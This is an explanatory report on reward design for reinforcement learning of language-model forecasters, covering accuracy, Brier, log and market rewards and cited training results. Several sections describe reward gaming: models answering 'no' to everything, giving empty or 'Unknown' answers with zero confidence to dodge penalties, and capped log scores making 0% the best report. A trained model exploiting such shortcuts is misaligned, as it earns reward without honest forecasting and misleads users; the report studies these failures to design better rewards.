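# Choosing rewards for reinforcement learning on resolved forecasting questions

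## How language models are trained on questions that later resolve

Reinforcement learning on resolved forecasting questions trains language models to estimate how likely real events are. A language model is a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a formula turns the answer into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. A forecast can be scored only after the event has been decided, whereas a mathematics answer can be checked immediately against the known solution. A resolved question is one about a real event whose outcome is now known, such as whether Real Madrid would beat Paris Saint-Germain (PSG) in a football match in July 2025.

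Training on questions that later resolve is attractive because no human has to grade the answers. As Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-as-Label*, the passage of time supplies the labels. The designer still has to choose the reward formula, which is the subject of this report. Training pushes a model towards whatever the formula rewards, and some formulas also reward a shortcut. A reward shortcut is a way to earn reward without better estimating the event's probability.

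### One question through the loop

The football match comes from Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe from a company that sells access to training infrastructure. The prompt gives the event (PSG vs Real Madrid) and the outcome in question (Real Madrid). It includes six short summaries of reference material, including one on PSG's season and one on Ousmane Dembélé's form, but not the betting price. The model must use information available through 8 July 2025, about 33 hours before the market closed, and answer with a single number between 0 and 1.

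The model writes some reasoning, about 600 tokens in the recipe's default set-up, and then its forecast. The model samples its words with some randomness, so the reasoning and forecast vary between attempts at the same prompt. The recipe collects 32 attempts per question. Suppose four of them end in forecasts of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60. Real Madrid did not win, so the outcome counts as 0. The recipe's reward is 1 minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome (a form of the Brier score), so the four attempts earn about 0.94, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.64.

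Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts on the same question. The four rewards here average 0.81, so the first two attempts are above average by 0.12 and 0.06, and the last two are below it by 0.02 and 0.17. The algorithm then makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. It does this for every token of an attempt, including the reasoning, although the reward depends only on the final number. If checking a team's recent form tends to precede better-scoring numbers over many questions, the model learns to do it more often.

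Training setups differ between teams. Turtel and colleagues used an automated pipeline to write 5,620 questions from dated news articles, and a separate language model with access to later news determined the outcomes. This model never saw the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise but give the forecaster nothing to exploit. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains an agent that can call tools and keep a notebook, and adds up the reward over a series of forecast dates.

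The reward must also cover answers in which the model fails to give a number. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an early version of this loop, describes penalizing such answers by either 1, the worst possible Brier loss, or 0.25. The milder penalty keeps training from collapsing, but 0.25 is also the Brier loss of a 50% forecast. A model whose forecasts on some kind of question have an average loss above 0.25 would therefore score better by giving no number. *AlphaBet* instead adds a separate reward for correct format. This leaves the best forecasting policy unchanged, assuming some policy can both forecast as well as possible and pass every format check.

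### Why past events can serve as future ones

Human forecasting contests are slow because people must commit to their forecasts before the event and then wait, sometimes for years. Developers can avoid this wait with language models. They train a model on text collected up to some date, its knowledge cutoff, so the model cannot have read about anything later. The model therefore has to forecast the answer to a question about an event after the cutoff, even if its trainers can already look it up. The forecasting company Mantic trained on about 10,000 such questions from August 2024 to December 2025, and in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* it describes each outcome as "known to us but not to the model".

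The same logic applies to testing. The football recipe trains on events that closed before 20 October 2025 and tests on events first observed on or after that date. It excludes the 49 events that straddled that date.

This approach depends on the model's cutoff date, which can be uncertain. Thinking Machines notes that the recipe's default model reportedly gives early 2025 as its own cutoff, which its publisher has not confirmed. Search tools can also reveal outcomes, since an ordinary web search in 2026 will return the result of a 2025 match. Both problems cause leakage, meaning that the model receives information about the outcome that was not available on the forecast date.

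### What trained forecasters can do

This training loop improves forecasts. Turtel and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-32B, an open model of moderate size, and tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. The original score was barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. But the trained model also beat a model from the same family that was seven times its size and had not been trained this way, which scored 0.211.

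Much of the gain was in calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about 70 of them. The model's average calibration error on the Metaculus questions fell from 0.22 to 0.10. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones, for example by saying 30% every day where it rains on three days in ten. Such forecasts lack resolution, which here means how far forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not, rather than a question resolving. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) state the usual aim as forecasts that are as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

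The umbrella problem appears in the football recipe's results. Always answering with the training set's overall frequency of YES scores 0.771 on its test questions. Before training, the recipe's two models scored only a little better, at 0.800 and 0.795. After training they scored 0.829 and 0.848. Progress was uneven, with one model falling back to 0.807 three quarters of the way through, and the test set had only 256 questions. Mantic's result is stronger evidence because it includes a comparison with the strongest general models of early 2026. Training raised the open model gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best of them, on a scale where 0 is a constant 50% and 100 is perfect foresight. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, the gain from training was 3 points instead of 7.

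AI forecasters have quickly caught up with people. Metaculus runs a recurring contest between a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, scored so that 0 means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The best individual professionals still had an edge, as four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

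Other contests give similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so it rests on an extrapolation. The Metaculus Cup needs no such extrapolation because people and bots enter it together. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes such bots, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that five bots were in the Cup's top ten on 20 August, including the one in first place. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general models are about six months behind.

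It is less clear how much of this comes from the training loop. Cassi AI's system, which leads ForecastBench, gathers evidence and combines the forecasts of several models. Mantic says it achieved its strong 2025 tournament results without any forecasting-specific training.

Prediction markets are harder to beat. People trade contracts that pay 1 if an event happens, and the price is the crowd's forecast of its probability, so a contract at 62 cents implies 62%. The closing price is the last price before the event starts or before a fixed cut-off. ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction platforms and shows participants a recent price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 entries against the market and found 442 significantly worse. None was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison was a little unfair to the entries, since it used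 a price ten days newer than the one in the prompts. But Dominus also calculated the score for repeating the older price, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better.

In the same analysis, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 when the prompt included the price and 51.5 when it didn't, on an index where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Nearly all of their apparent skill on these questions came from the price, and repeating it unchanged would have scored slightly higher, at 70.9.

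### A correct forecast that never earns the top reward

In forecasting, unlike in mathematics, a correct answer can earn less than the maximum reward. Levy (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a fair die. The correct forecast that it will land on six is 1/6, but the outcome is either 1 or 0, so the correct forecast never earns the maximum reward.

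Under the football recipe's formula, a forecast of 1/6 scores 0.97 when the die does not show a six and 0.31 when it does. A forecast of 0 scores 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. So in five rolls out of six the overconfident forecast beats the correct one, and GRPO, applied to that single question, reinforces the overconfident forecast. When the die does show a six, a forecast of 1 beats both. The correct forecast is best only on average, scoring 0.861 against 0.833 for the forecast of 0.

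That lead is small compared with the variation from roll to roll. It takes about 80 rolls before the honest forecast's average lead is twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for telling a real difference from luck. This randomness is called outcome noise, and it arises because even a correct probability is scored against a single yes or no. Real training sets hold between one thousand and ten thousand questions, nearly all different. The model can't learn which forecasts are better from any one question, so it has to learn from patterns across them.

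Averages still give a designer something firm to work with. Let q be the event's probability given the information available when the model answers, p the forecast the model reports, and y the outcome, 1 or 0. If a reward pays R(p, y), its expected value is

q · R(p, 1) + (1 − q) · R(p, 0).

A candidate formula is a strictly proper scoring rule if, for every q, this expression is largest only at p = q. Honest reporting then maximizes the expected reward. The Brier score meets this condition. For example, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, and 0.25 for saying either 50% or 90%.

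A proper scoring rule determines which policy is best, but not how training gets there. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five scoring rules as rewards, using the same model, data and number of training steps. The resulting forecasters differed in accuracy, calibration and how much of the probability scale they used.

Designers have four main candidates for the reward. The first is binary accuracy, which gives a reward of 1 when the forecast falls on the right side of 50%. The second is a proper score, usually the Brier or logarithmic score. The other two use market prices. One rewards the profit on a bet at the current price m, and the other rewards beating the closing price c, which means betting in the direction the price later moves. The table applies all four to one forecast. The event's true chance is 0.7 and the model reports 0.7. The market price is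 0.60, so the model buys one contract, and the price closes at 0.65 whether or not the event occurs.

| Reward | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Brier score (negative) | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Profit at the market price | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| Beating the closing price | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The important point in the last column is whether the model could have raised its expected reward, or kept it just as high, by reporting something other than 0.7. The size of the numbers is unimportant because GRPO uses only differences in reward between answers to the same question.

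## What a binary accuracy reward pays for

Binary accuracy, the usual reward in mathematics training, reduces a probability forecast on a yes/no question to "yes" or "no", normally with a threshold of 0.5. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, counts any forecast of 0.5 or more as a "yes".

The model earns 1 if the outcome it rated more likely happens and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is q when p is above one half and 1 − q when p is below. Only the side of one half that p falls on affects the expected reward. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasts of 0.51, 0.70 and 0.99 all have an expected reward of 0.70, while a forecast of 0.49 has an expected reward of 0.30. Accuracy is a proper scoring rule because no forecast does better in expectation than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because every other forecast on the same side of one half does equally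 well. A win-or-lose comparison with the closing price would have a similar flaw.

In the four attempts at the Real Madrid question, the forecasts of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 each receive a reward of 1, and the forecast of 0.60 receives 0. The average reward is 0.75, so GRPO reinforces the first three forecasts equally. If all four had been below 0.5, they would have received the same reward and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

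Forecasts on the same side of one half tie in expected reward, but the reward still favours extreme numbers because a model's forecasts vary between attempts. Suppose the event has a 70% chance and one attempt in five falls below one half. The average expected reward is then 0.62. Shifting all the forecasts upwards until none falls below one half raises the average to 0.70, without any new information about the event.

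The pull towards extremes is easiest to calculate for a model that assigns a probability to each option directly and draws one option at random as its answer. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) expect a reward of 1 or 0 to make such models overconfident. If the true probability of "yes" is q, the average training step under that reward changes the model's probability of "yes", p, in proportion to 2q − 1. At q = 0.7 this is positive whatever the value of p, so training keeps pushing p towards 1. The remedy they describe subtracts the chosen option's own probability from its reward, so a "yes" drawn with probability 0.6 gets 0.4 if right and −0.6 if wrong. The average step is then proportional to q − p, which is zero when the model's probability is correct, and it follows the gradient of the Brier score.

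### Always answering "no"

Most forecasting questions resolve "no", because people tend to ask whether something notable will happen by a deadline. In the data behind *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the held-out ones resolved "yes". A model that answers "no" to everything is therefore right 73% of the time in training and 71.5% in testing. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports similar "yes" rates of 29.1% for 1,499 automatically written questions and about 30% for Metaculus.

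Always answering "no" is a shortcut to a binary accuracy reward, and sometimes even a perfectly informed forecaster can't beat it. For example, if half the questions have a 10% chance of "yes" and half have a 44% chance, the average chance is 27%. A forecaster who knows which questions are which still does best by answering "no" to all of them, and gets the same average reward, 0.73, as one who can't tell the questions apart. The Brier score does reward this knowledge, giving the informed forecaster an average loss of 0.168, against 0.197 for one who says 27% every time.

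GRPO can also get stuck on always answering "no". Once the model answers "no" in every attempt at a question, the rewards are equal and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Balancing the training set so that half the questions resolve "yes" would cut the average reward for always answering "no" to 0.5, but forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 would still earn the same reward. The model would also be training on questions where events happen far more often than in the ones it will later face.

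### What bettors lose by choosing on accuracy

Sports bettors faced this problem before anyone trained language models to forecast. A bettor needs to know whether the price is too low, not just which side is likely to win. If a favourite wins 75% of the time, a contract that costs 0.80 and pays 1 when it wins loses 0.05 on average, even though predicting the favourite is usually right. In *Wages of wins*, Zimmermann (2017) tested match predictions as bets on college basketball, the NBA (professional basketball) and the NFL (American football), and found that high accuracy did not automatically bring high pay-outs, because pay-outs depended on which kinds of match the model got right.

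Walsh and Joshi (2024), in *Machine learning for sports betting*, trained models on several NBA seasons, chose among them by either accuracy or calibration, and simulated bets on one season at published odds. The models chosen by calibration returned +34.69% on average, and those chosen by accuracy returned −35.17%. In the best case, the returns were +36.93% and +5.56% respectively. A later survey, *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (2024), describes the result as 69.86% higher average returns, but 69.86 is the difference in percentage points between a gain and a loss. Returns this large from a single season are unlikely to repeat, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size. The experiment also used calibration only to choose between finished models and did not test it as a training reward.

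*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) also found that similar picks can lead to very different returns. Four language-model agents forecast and bet on the tournament's 104 matches. They mostly picked the same winners, but their returns ranged from −18.1% to +10.3%, depending on how much they staked and how far they took the price into account. With so few matches, luck could explain much of that range. Betting $100 on the market favourite in every match made $1,041, more than any of the agents made.

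Good calibration is not enough either. In the World Cup test, the agent with the best-calibrated confidence in its top pick had the worst Brier score. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) found something similar in Italian football. Its statistical model gave home-win probabilities that needed almost no correction, with a calibration slope of 0.995, compared with 1.103 for the market and an ideal of 1. The market still forecast better because its probabilities had more resolution, meaning that they moved further from the average when there was reason to. A designer who replaces accuracy therefore needs a reward that counts both calibration and resolution, as the Brier score does.

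### Where accuracy is a sensible reward

Accuracy suits a user who needs only a pick and for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad, such as someone entering a competition to name match winners. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20% needs more than a pick, because they have to tell 10% from 40%. Accuracy also works when the available information almost settles the answer, as in mathematics problems, because q is then close to 0 or 1 and an extreme forecast is nearly correct.

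A third case is a free-form question, where the main difficulty is finding the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, give the example of who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. A model can't earn any reward here by always saying "no". They note that faulty reasoning still has about an even chance of success on a yes/no question, so a right answer to a free-form question is better evidence of good reasoning. But a user will want to know how likely the named person is to be confirmed, so the model gives an answer and a confidence.

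### Scoring an answer and a confidence together

For a free-form question, let p be the confidence the model states, q the chance that its answer is right, and y the result, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The main rewards in use differ only in the size of a bonus b for being right:

reward = b · y − (p − y)².

The bonus does not depend on p, so for any given answer the model still does best by stating its true confidence. Its expected reward is then (b − 1)q + q², which the table gives for three sizes of bonus. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0 in every row.

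| Bonus b | If right | If wrong | Honest model expects | At q = 0.1 | At q = 0.5 | At q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −(1 − p)² | −p² | q² − q | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 1 − (1 − p)² | −p² | q² | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2 − (1 − p)² | −p² | q + q² | 0.11 | 0.75 | 1.71 |

The names of these rewards are confusing because the papers start from different versions of the Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add correctness to the ordinary Brier score (b = 0), so they describe b = 1 as correctness plus Brier. Chandak and colleagues call that same reward "Brier" alone, and b = 2 accuracy plus Brier. They start from the version for many possible answers, which adds up the squared error on each one. If the model puts p on its own answer and nothing on any other, the penalty for a wrong answer is p² plus 1 for the true answer it missed.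 Adding 1 to every score gives the b = 1 row. They acknowledge that assuming zero probability on all other answers is not strictly correct, since a model may well give some probability to answers it didn't name.

With no bonus, the best policy is to give a nonsense answer with zero confidence. This can't happen on a yes/no question, because the question fixes the event. On a free-form question, the model chooses the answer before estimating its probability, and the probability is easy to estimate if the answer is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained for correctness. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect but reduced its accuracy to 0. When they applied the reward only to the text after the answer, where the model assesses its own confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

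A bonus of 1 is the smallest that removes this problem. The expected reward is then q², which always rises with q, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability of being right. Damani and colleagues prove this, and show that a large enough bonus has the same effect for any scoring rule with bounded penalties.

They tested the b = 1 reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed neither, one or both of the necessary paragraphs, each in a third of the 20,000 training examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, the same error as always stating 100% confidence. Adding the Brier term gave 62.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03. On mathematics problems, the Brier term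 cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy, from 72.9% to 72.7%.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the correctness-only model, which never had to state a confidence during training. But asking it at test time to analyse its uncertainty first reduced the error only to 0.34. Training on correctness alone also worsened calibration on subjects outside the training data. Averaged over six other question sets, the calibration error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46, while training with the Brier term reduced it from 0.40 to 0.21.

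Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below one half. As with binary accuracy on yes/no questions, the best response depends only on whether the probability is above or below one half. The calibration error remained high at 0.31.

### Why the log score needs a larger bonus

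If the designer keeps the bonus of 1 but replaces the Brier term with the log score, a right answer earns 1 + ln p and a wrong one earns ln(1 − p). A nonsense answer with a confidence of zero earns ln 1, which is 0. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, so the nonsense answer is the better policy. An honest answer does better than nonsense only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. Below about 27%, an honest answer's expected reward falls as its chance of being right rises.

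Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed bonus fully fixes this, because the log penalty grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0 or 1. In practice, a designer can cap the penalty by restricting the model's stated confidence to between 0.1% and 99.9%. A bonus of 7 is then enough, as is a bonus of 1 with the log score divided by 7.

Damani and colleagues showed the failure in a toy task. The model was given up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to predict the next one. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with a confidence of zero if it was really unsure. It predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly under the Brier version, but under the log version it answered −1 almost every time and got none right.

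The log version did not collapse on HotpotQA. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its calibration error 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier term. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the model's size. The prompt may also have mattered, since the toy task offered the model a worthless answer, while on HotpotQA the model would have had to find one itself.

### OpenForecaster and the answer "Unknown"

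Forecasting is a harder test of the b = 1 reward than HotpotQA, because the model is usually wrong. Chandak and colleagues used language models to write about 52,000 free-form questions from news articles, then trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on them. The resulting forecaster is called OpenForecaster. The answers are short, mostly names of people and places, and a second model judges whether the forecaster's answer matches the true one. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 19.3% of the validation questions correctly.

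At such low chances, the expected reward with b = 1 barely changes with the model's chance of being right. If research raises that chance from 5% to 10%, the expected reward rises by only 0.0075. A model that states confidence p when its true chance is q has an expected reward of p(2q − p), which is negative when p is more than twice q. For example, stating 25% when the true chance is 10% gives an expected reward of −0.0125, so the model would do better to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. With b = 2, the same research raises the expected reward by 0.0575, nearly eight times as much, and the same overconfident guess has an expected reward of 0.0875.

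Chandak and colleagues trained the model on the full set with each of three rewards and compared the results on 207 questions from *The Guardian* in July 2025. They measured forecast quality with the b = 1 score, where higher is better and a constant confidence of zero scores 0.

- **Accuracy alone** (1 or 0, whatever the stated confidence) led to a negative score, so the stated confidences were worse than useless.
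- **The b = 1 reward** improved both accuracy and the score, but accuracy rose less than under the b = 2 reward. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its attempts.
- **The b = 2 reward** gave higher accuracy than b = 1 and an equal score. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of attempts.

The larger bonus doesn't change the best confidence to state, so an honest model now names its best candidate and gives it, for instance, an 8% chance, which is more useful to a reader than "Unknown". The lower rate of "Unknown" therefore doesn't mean that the model was bluffing. The evidence for b = 2 comes from a small validation set, but it agrees with the calculation above. The published version of the paper, *Curating the Future* (2026), keeps a reward that combines accuracy and calibration.

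Training on one kind of question did little for the other. In a separate experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions that were either all free-form or all yes/no. Free-form training raised its score on free-form validation questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while yes/no training raised it only to 0.004. Free-form training also did not improve results on yes/no questions from Metaculus. The researchers therefore trained the final model on both kinds, using the b = 2 reward for free-form questions and the Brier score without a bonus for 2,000 yes/no questions.

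## Choosing between the Brier score and the log score

The main alternative to the Brier score, which OpenForecaster used for its yes/no questions, is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. As rewards, the two are

Brier: −(p − y)²

Log: y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)

A perfect forecast scores 0 under both rules, and any other forecast scores less. Since y is either 1 or 0, only one of the two log terms counts on any question. A forecast of 0.7 gets a log score of ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work on scoring reverses the signs so that lower is better. Published Brier scores usually follow that convention.

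### What an error costs under each score

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that proper scores encourage forecasters to be careful as well as honest. The proofs that the Brier and log scores are strictly proper are short and also show how much each score penalizes each kind of error.

Under the Brier score, the expected reward is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

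The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the total is highest when p = q. Any other forecast loses (p − q)² on average.

Under the log score, the expected reward is q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / (p(1 − p)),

which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it. The expected reward therefore peaks at p = q. Subtracting its value at p from its value at q gives the average loss from misreporting:

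q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For small errors, it is approximately (p − q)² / (2q(1 − q)). The log score therefore penalizes the same small error twice as much as the Brier score does when the true chance is 50%, and about 25 times as much when the true chance is 2%.

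| True chance q | Forecast p | Cost under Brier | Cost under log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.041 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.011 |

Under the Brier score, forecasting 40% when the true probability is 50% adds about 28 times as much to the expected loss as forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 2%. Under the log score, the second error adds twice as much as the first.

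The last two rows show errors of equal size in opposite directions. The Brier score gives them the same penalty, but the log score gives the overconfident forecast of 5% nearly twice the penalty of the cautious forecast of 15%. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) found that, in general, the less certain of two forecasts with equal and opposite errors gets the better log score.

The two scores also differ when a question has three or more possible outcomes. The log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that it is essentially the only proper score with this property. Suppose two forecasts of a football match both give the home side 50%. The first splits the rest evenly between a draw and an away win, and the second puts it all on a draw. If the home side wins, both get the same log score, but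 the many-outcome version of the Brier score gives the first a loss of 0.375 and the second a loss of 0.5.

### Which uses need accurate small probabilities

The right choice depends on what people will do with the forecasts. Forecast errors harm someone with a single threshold, such as the 20% umbrella rule described earlier, only when they put the forecast on the wrong side of it. Suppose instead that many people use the same forecast, each with a different threshold t for acting. A person who fails to act before the event loses 1 − t, and a person who acts needlessly loses t. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is half the Brier score. Weighting each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the log score, and makes a threshold of 1% count about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

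The log score therefore suits decisions that depend on small chances. An insurer covering a loss of $1 million should charge at least $20,000 if the chance of the loss is 2%, but only $1,000 if it is 0.1%. Small chances also matter in earthquake forecasting, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) stresses that the right score depends on the purpose of the forecast. The difference between 2% and 0.1% hardly matters to someone deciding whether to bet on a team at roughly even odds, but the difference between 40% and 50% does.

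The choice of score can also change which forecaster looks best. *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule* applied a wide family of proper scores to forecasts of world events and found that the conclusions depended heavily on which score was used. Earlier comparisons found little difference, but they typically used only a few popular scores.

A forecast of exactly 0% for an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity. Some statisticians consider this too harsh. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* responds that a forecaster shouldn't give 0% to a possible event anyway, and cites Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has happened s times in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate is never zero. After 98 days without the event, it is 1% for the next day. That may be good advice for forecasters, but training software still needs a finite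 score when a model writes "0".

### How a limit on the log score can break it

One common way to keep the log score finite is to clip the forecast before scoring it, so that anything below 0.1% counts as 0.1% and anything above 99.9% counts as 99.9%. On a yes/no question, every forecast from 0% to 0.1% then earns the same score, whether or not the event happens. Honest reporting is still optimal, but training can't teach the model to distinguish a one-in-ten-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance, so the log score's advantage on rare events stops at 0.1%.

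The other way is to cap the reward, for instance by replacing anything below −5 with −5. A forecast of 0% now loses 5 if the event happens and loses nothing if it doesn't. For an event with a true chance of 1%, the expected rewards are

honest 1%: 0.01 · ln 0.01 + 0.99 · ln 0.99 = −0.046 − 0.010 = −0.056

reported 0%: 0.01 · (−5) + 0.99 · 0 = −0.050

The model does better by saying that the event is impossible. For an event with a 5% chance, the honest forecast is better again, at −0.199 against −0.250. The two are equal when

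5q = −q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q).

For small q the last term is close to q, so the condition becomes 5 = 1 − ln q, which gives q = e⁻⁴, or about 1.8%. Below that, 0% is the best report. By the same approximation, a cap at −L makes 0% the best report for any event with a chance below e^(1 − L).

The log reward in *AlphaBet* has a version of this problem. It raises the probability of the outcome that occurred to at least 0.001 but doesn't lower high probabilities to match, so the reward can't fall below −6.9. The paper proves that this score is improper, using an event with a chance below 0.1%. By the calculation above, giving 0 scores better than giving the true probability for possible events with a chance up to about 0.27%. The prompt includes an instruction never to give 0 to an outcome that isn't truly impossible, so the reward conflicts with the prompt for such events. The gain from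 giving 0 is small, only 0.006 in the 1% example above, and the main *AlphaBet* runs avoid the problem by using the Brier score, which needs no limit.

### One model trained on five scores

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* is the most direct comparison of proper scores as training rewards. Its five training runs all started from gpt-oss-120b and differed only in the reward.

The 8,041 yes/no questions concerned news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead. One, dated 3 December 2025, was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. Its prompt included ten summaries of recent news articles, several of which reported progress in peace talks. The team used 7,076 questions for training and held back 965 for testing. Each run lasted 200 steps, with eight attempts per question. The software clipped probabilities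 to between 0.001 and 0.999. The log reward was still proper, but it could not fall below −6.9 for a valid forecast.

Besides the log and Brier scores, the team used three less common ones. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two are beta scores, which set the weights on decision thresholds directly. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low thresholds, with a peak at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) puts most weight on thresholds around 50%.

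The table shows the results over five forecasts per test question. Ranking (AUC-ROC) is the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't.

| Training reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Ranking | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
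| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

Training on any of the five rewards improved the Brier score by more than chance would explain. For comparison, always answering 27%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the training set, would score about 0.204. The Brier scores of the log-trained and Brier-trained models differ by only 0.0005, about a fortieth of what either model gained from training.

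Beta(8,8) did clearly worse than the others, probably because it barely rewards accuracy at low probabilities, where most good forecasts on these questions lie. Its weight at 10% is less than a thousandth of its weight at 50%, so improving a forecast from 10% to 3% barely raises the reward. The score is still strictly proper, but its training signal is too weak to matter over most of the useful range.

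Training on a score also wasn't always the best way to do well on it. The team graded every model on all five scores, and only the log-trained and Brier-trained models came first on the score they were trained on. The Beta(8,8) model came last of the five trained models on its own score. A designer whose model will be judged by an unusual score may therefore do better to train it on the log or Brier score.

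### Similar accuracy from different kinds of error

The team also split each improvement into changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the variation between forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the rest of that variation. The figures below are estimates from a statistical model, given as percentages of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means that training made that component worse.

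| Training reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

The largest improvement under every reward was lower bias. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model, which fits the low share of "yes" outcomes. Much of what they learned may therefore have been that most events people ask about don't happen. Learning this is useful, but it doesn't require a better understanding of any particular event.

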